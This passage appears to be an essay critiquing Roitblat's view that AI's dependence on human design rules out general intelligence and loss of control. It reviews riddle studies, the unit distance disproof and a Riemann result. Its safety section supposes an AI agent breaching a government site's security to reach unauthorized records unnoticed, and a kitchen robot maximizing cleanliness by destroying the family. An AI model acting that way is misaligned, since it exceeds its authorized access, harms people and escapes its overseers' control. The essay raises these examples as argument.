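Roitblat's argument is stronger if "representation" means the whole description of a problem, including its states and moves. AlphaZero learned which features of a position matter, but its states and moves were always those of chess. MuZero formed its own internal states, but the available moves stayed the same. Neither program could decide that a different game would be better to play. So premise 1 is true of states, moves and goals in these programs, but false of relevant features, and finding a relevant feature is often the whole difficulty of an insight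 problem. For example, a person can solve the mutilated checkerboard problem by thinking about color, without changing the squares or dominoes.

### Problems that need a new structure

Premise 2 is easy to accept. Roitblat writes that anyone who has passed high school algebra can calculate with *E* = *mc*², but formulating it required Einstein to see mass and energy in a way that contradicted the physics of the time. Roitblat's other example comes from the history of AI. Researchers knew that multilayer networks could solve problems that one-layer networks could not, but they didn't know how to train the multilayer ones. Several people over time arrived at backpropagation, which adjusts each parameter according to its share of the error. Gradient descent in a one-layer network could not have produced that idea.

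But people don't build new structures from nothing either, as Roitblat himself points out in the TechTalks article. Learning from rewards can only select among actions the learner can already perform, he writes, and those actions come from genes in animals and from designers in AI. Pigeons will peck at a lighted disc in a dark box even without a reward, which made them convenient subjects for the behaviorist B. F. Skinner. If a pigeon can learn despite its inherited habits, a program's built-in structure doesn't by itself prevent it from learning something new.

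Premise 3 follows from Roitblat's definition of general intelligence as the ability to solve the full range of problems that people solve. If "people" means humanity as a whole, no single person is generally intelligent, since hardly anyone has revolutionized physics. Roitblat avoids this conclusion by requiring only the ability to solve smaller problems of the same form.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. People chose the structure within which a system learns, but the system might still produce a new structure when it runs. Programmers use a language with a fixed grammar, designed by people, to describe problems that its designers never thought of. Einstein wrote his equation with familiar symbols. A program that writes text or code could write down a new set of states and moves for a problem, even if its designers fixed every step of its training. Experiments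 are needed to find out whether a given program can do this well.

In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024), Roitblat argues that language models lack the concepts they would need to understand language. They learn to predict the next word, so he concludes that they contain only statistical relations among words. He asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it answered that they weigh the same. He searched the web and found thousands of results for the familiar riddle, in which both weights are a pound, but only one for his version. ChatGPT had apparently given the answer to the familiar riddle.

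That explains the mistake well, but people make the same kind of mistake. The educated people who try to solve the sock puzzle from the ratio of colors are also following a familiar pattern, and Roitblat doesn't conclude that they have no concepts. AlphaZero also shows the risk of inferring what a network contains from how it was trained. Its training rewarded only accurate predictions of moves and results, yet researchers found chess concepts inside it. This doesn't prove that language models have concepts, but it means that a description of their training can't settle the question.

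### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed an especially strong version of the idea that a general method could be sufficient. They argued that maximizing a reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would presumably need to recognize dirty utensils, remember where things go, and persuade young children to make less mess.

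Roitblat's TechTalks article replies to this paper. He calls its argument circular because the paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares it to Molière's joke about a student who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He adds that a reward can only select. Rewards will not teach a mouse thrown into a cave to fly and use sonar like a bat. That would take a supply of mutations and perhaps millions of years.

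The charge of circularity is only partly fair. A successful agent is intelligent by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether a simple reward would lead a robot to acquire language or memory, and the answer is uncertain. Roitblat's point about selection is better, because a designer can't tell from a reward for cleanliness what kind of machine could learn to talk to children.

But evolution is an awkward example for Roitblat, because copying errors and selection eventually produced bats, and people who can frame their own problems, without a designer supplying the structure. So a process with no understanding of a problem can create new structures if it has enough variation. Current AI may have too little variation or need far too much time. Those would be practical limits, and Roitblat would need evidence of how large they are to show that current methods can't overcome them.

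### From dependence to safety

Roitblat also uses his argument to dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe. In the 2021 article adapted from his book, he writes that better machines may change people's jobs, but "there will be no robo-apocalypse." His reason, given in 2025, is that models that depend on people to this extent "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent." He says he does not mean to debate future risks directly. He thinks the foreseeable danger comes from the stupidity of machines, from people who misuse them, and from people who believe machines can do things they can't. He worries that laws based on a misunderstanding of AI will be ineffective or harmful.

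This argument conflates depending on people for design with depending on them for control. A system that people designed can still run outside their control, so a list of their contributions doesn't show whether anyone can stop it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Morris had written all of it, and it framed no problems of its own, but it spread so much faster than he had intended that it overloaded thousands of computers.

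Harm doesn't require the ability to frame problems either. Breaking into a computer system is much like a path problem, because the attacker has a set of possible commands and can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess without being generally intelligent, and a program could likewise become very good at breaking into computers.

People can also supply the wrong success criterion. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Its designers would have to add rules against this, and a more capable robot would need more rules. Glukhov, like Roitblat, thinks that reward alone doesn't explain intelligence. But the robot in Glukhov's example is dangerous because it depends on people for its goal and can't correct a goal that they described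 badly.

Roitblat's claim about control also looks too strong for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect health statistics, and the agent gets past a government website's security and reaches records that nobody authorized it to see. The agent carries all the debt that Roitblat describes, because people designed it, trained it and gave it the task. Yet the people responsible might not find out what it did for months. Such a breach would be hard to reconcile with the claim that dependent models cannot escape control, unless "control" only means that people can switch a model off once they find out what it has done. It would not, however, show that AI could end human existence.

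Roitblat could call a breach like this machine stupidity. "Stupidity" would then have to cover systems that are good at a task but bad at judging its limits. Such systems become more dangerous as they get better at the task.

### How far away is general intelligence?

Roitblat's confidence about safety also rests on general intelligence being out of reach for now. He thinks the discoveries it still needs may never come. But he also says nobody can predict when they will arrive, and people may not recognize them when they do. Progress may appear to stall and then jump. Roitblat writes that after the right insights, general intelligence may be "only a small step" away.

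If that is right, the failures of today's models are weak evidence of how much time is left. Someone who expected gradual progress could take comfort from a machine still far from human ability, but Roitblat can't, because he thinks there may be no intermediate stage in which the new methods partly work. His own example of backpropagation is less alarming, since the idea took several people to develop, and decades passed before networks trained with it became widely useful. But one slow case is not much to rely on, and he doesn't offer it as a guide to timing. His argument gives some reason to doubt that adjusting parameters will be enough, but no reason to think that the missing ideas are far away. Without such a reason, he had no basis for ruling out a catastrophe as flatly as he did in 2021.

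## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

In February 2025, Roitblat wrote that generative models can report insight solutions that people have already found, because the Web is full of descriptions of them. He predicted that the models would not be able to solve insight problems "for which there is no known answer", which he said a general intelligence would need to do. Later results can test this prediction.

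### What a correct answer proves

Roitblat also argues that a correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it. Missing cookies don't show who took them, and a student can pass a test by knowing the subject or by having seen the answer key. General intelligence would produce correct answers, but other things would too, so inferring general intelligence from a high score is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

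His main example is ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Roitblat imagines developers who generate every pattern that fits the test, pay people to label each one with its rule, and have a model report the labels. He calls this plausible, but labeling every pattern is impossible, because a 30-by-30 grid can be filled with the test's ten colors in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways. Developers could still label a large number of likely puzzles, and a high score alone wouldn't show that they had done so.

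In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that general intelligence is already here. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think people should judge machines as they judge each other. People infer understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside another person's head, and no single test is decisive.

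The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. People trust the inference from right answers to intelligence in other people because they know that an unaided human brain produced the answers. With a machine, they should consider what they know about how it was made.

Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, but his point also shows what could count against Roitblat. A look-up table holds only answers that someone put into it, so a model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have retrieved the answer. Researchers can also test for recall by altering a familiar puzzle so that the memorized answer is wrong. A model's written solution is evidence too. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) found that models solved many brainteasers without brute force, but tried possibilities one by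 one on some where the human solution did not. Since Roitblat predicted what models would fail to solve, he can't treat every success as irrelevant. The remaining question is who supplied the problem, the representation and the success criterion.

### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took thirty riddles like this one and removed the trick by changing a few words. In the new version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

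Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In nine-tenths of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, they had looked for a trick that was no longer there. The researchers also tested how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the beginning of each one and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

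This supports Roitblat's view that models often report known solutions. It doesn't show that they can't find new ones, because the altered riddles require no insight. The models were also tested without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. On the 149 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), this mode raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 30% to 60%, although two other models gained only 8 and 10 percentage points.

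Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether all of them can end up the same color. They can't, and remainders show why. Dividing the three counts by three leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one from two of the counts and adds two to the third, which lowers every remainder by one, except that 0 becomes 2. The three remainders therefore always differ, but if all 45 chameleons were the same color, they would all be 0.

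The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons and equally many yellow ones, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon maroon. OpenAI's o1 model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was flawed. It calculated remainders as in the original puzzle, found that they no longer ruled out a single color, and concluded that a single color was possible. Remainders can show only that an outcome is impossible, just as coloring a board can show only that dominoes won't cover it.

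All ten models did worse on the easy versions, although the newer ones' scores fell less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. Every model they tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the same puzzles in the familiar wording. The models could often follow the logic, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle led them to wrong answers.

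### Finding a representation and recognizing it

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, used Japanese children's riddles that require a new representation. Many depend on hearing or dividing a word differently. A well-known riddle of this type is "Which *pan* (bread) can nobody eat?" The answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan.

A group of 126 people averaged 52.9% on 120 riddles. Models designed to reason before answering averaged 17.6%, and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest of the 38 models, scored within the margin of error around the human average. The riddles came from a public website, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them. But most models did so badly that having seen the riddles can't have helped them much.

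Some models came up with the right answer and then gave a different one. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the written reasoning of four models and found the right answer in 5% to 39% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. A text search can't distinguish a serious candidate from a passing mention, so these figures may be too high. Still, they suggest that a model can find a new way to read a riddle without recognizing that it is the right one.

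Models have a similar difficulty when they restate problems. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite problems in mathematics, logic and programming without seeing the answers. The rewrites spelled out the steps, recast the problem as a different type of task, or replaced a story with symbols. Eight models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of the original problems. With the best version of each problem, picked afterward, they would have solved between 80.0% and 86.4%. Part of that gain comes from several tries, but extra tries at the original wording helped much less.

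Picking a version in advance was the hard part. When GPT-4o decided which problems to rewrite and how, accuracy on those problems fell by 5.6 points. A simple rule that the researchers derived from earlier results raised accuracy by 11 points on the problems the rule selected. A machine wrote the useful representations, but people chose the kinds of rewrite and supplied the better selection rule.

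d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for sudden changes of approach in more than a million written solutions. They trained small models on mathematics, sliding-block puzzles and cryptic crosswords, in which the solver has to read a clue in an unexpected way. About 6% of the solutions contained a change of approach, and the changes seldom helped. In mathematics, the smallest model got 14% right when it changed its approach and 33% when it didn't.

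Models may change course mainly when a problem is hard for them, but attempts with a change were still less accurate when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. On crosswords, the closest of the three tasks to insight problems, the raw figures were 20% right after a change and 10% without one, but there were so few changes that the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

Telling the model to reconsider worked better, raising its accuracy in mathematics from 32% to 41%, but a person had decided when it should reconsider. The result may not hold for much larger models, and the method detects only changes that a model puts into words. Insight is hard to observe in people too. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) warns that someone can solve an insight problem without having an "Aha" moment.

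### The unit distance problem

An unsolved problem is a better test of the prediction than any puzzle. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

A grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart if its points are closer together. If neighboring points are a fifth of a unit apart, points five steps apart are one unit apart. A point well inside the grid has four such partners along its row and column. It has eight more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 partners per point, and since every pair involves two points, a large grid of *n* points has about 6*n* pairs.

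As the grid grew, Erdős used distances with more and more combinations of this kind, which gave *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

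Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, explain the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Each grid point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these numbers with numbers from richer systems called number fields. Each number in these systems corresponds to a list of *f* points on the plane, and *f* can be as large as one likes.

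The construction uses special numbers whose lists contain only points at distance one from the origin. It starts with all the numbers whose lists stay within a fixed distance of the origin. If two of these differ by a special number, they are one unit apart at every place in their lists. Keeping only the point at the same place in each list gives a set of points on the plane, and those pairs are still one unit apart.

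Suppose this gives at most *A* to the power *f* points and at least *B* to the power *f* pairs, with *B* greater than *A*. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log *B* / log *A*. If *A* were 10 and *B* were 11, that exponent would be about 1.04, however large *f* became. The rest of the proof uses existing number theory to show that suitable number fields exist.

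The model's representation was not entirely new, since Erdős's grid was already a set of numbers in a number field. But Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize the grid is to choose one number field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives Erdős's result again whichever field a mathematician chooses, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. As in the bookworm puzzle, someone with half of the right idea gets no sign of being on the right track. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and changed the field.

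Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to disprove the conjecture with number fields. He thought of letting *f* grow, but found the idea intimidating and made no progress. Tim Gowers had thought a little about the problem but had never considered looking for a counterexample, which is what the model spent most of its reasoning doing. Arul Shankar, who read that reasoning, says the model tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

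People supplied the problem, which came from a collection of Erdős's questions that OpenAI had given the model. They also supplied the success criterion, that the proof be correct. The model supplied the representation. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics or for this problem. Computers have also checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a version that is 14,831 lines long in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and assumes only two results from earlier work.

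So Roitblat's prediction has failed. The problem had no known answer, and much of the difficulty was finding a representation that led to one. His related claim, that models can't switch between two approaches unless designers build in both, doesn't fit Shankar's account either.

Roitblat might reply that the model only combined known ideas. He writes that a model given every paper on tiling could probably pick out the coloring argument. But those papers already apply the argument to tilings, whereas nobody had applied these ideas from number theory to Erdős's question. People who solve insight problems also start with the knowledge they need, according to Batchelder and Alexander.

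It is less clear whether the insight was deep. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thinks a few would have been enough here, such as looking for a counterexample, generalizing the known construction and letting the number fields grow. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts could have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no particular reason to. She adds that one success doesn't show how often AI produces false proofs. Both points limit what the result shows about models' general ability, but a single success refutes a prediction that they would fail.

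### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from some trivial cases, all the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated checking to 60 other copies of itself, while people did little more than encourage it.

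This is weaker evidence against Roitblat's view than the unit distance proof is. Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise an existing figure, and a higher figure doesn't by itself show that Claude found a new representation.

### Machines that make methods

Roitblat counts the method of learning among the things people supply, and backpropagation is one of his examples of human insight. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a machine produce a learning rule. They trained a population of game-playing programs along with a separate network that determined how the programs updated themselves, and they adjusted this network so that the programs learned to score higher. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on Atari video games and also did well in environments the researchers had not used to find it.

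The machine found the rule, an item of anthropogenic debt that people would otherwise have supplied, but people still provided the games, the scores and the space of possible rules. Finding the rule was itself a path problem, one level above learning to play the games.

### Work without an answer key

The unit distance proof and the learning rule both had a definite test, because a proof is either correct or not and a game has a score. Roitblat's ill-structured problems often have no such test, and there is much less evidence about them. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, for example, used only tasks with clear right answers, and they leave open whether their findings hold for open-ended reasoning.

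Some results suggest that models judge their own work poorly when they can't check it against an answer. In the Japanese riddles, some models passed over a correct answer they had already written down, and the rewrites GPT-4o chose did more harm than good. Wood also warns that AI may often persuade people with a false proof more easily than it can find a correct one.

This is the part of Roitblat's position that still has some support. Models can now find new representations for problems people have posed, at least when a proof can show whether they succeeded. They are less reliable at recognizing a good answer without such a test, but that doesn't mean they can't do it at all.

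None of these studies tests whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it wrote that people still choose the problems that matter. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems, while a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity.

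Chen and his co-authors concede, in a passage of the *Nature* commentary quoted at Daily Nous, that language models don't form independent goals. They think a system without such goals can still be intelligent, like an oracle that answers only when asked. Roitblat sets a higher standard, since he expects a general intelligence to handle a problem from its inception. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.
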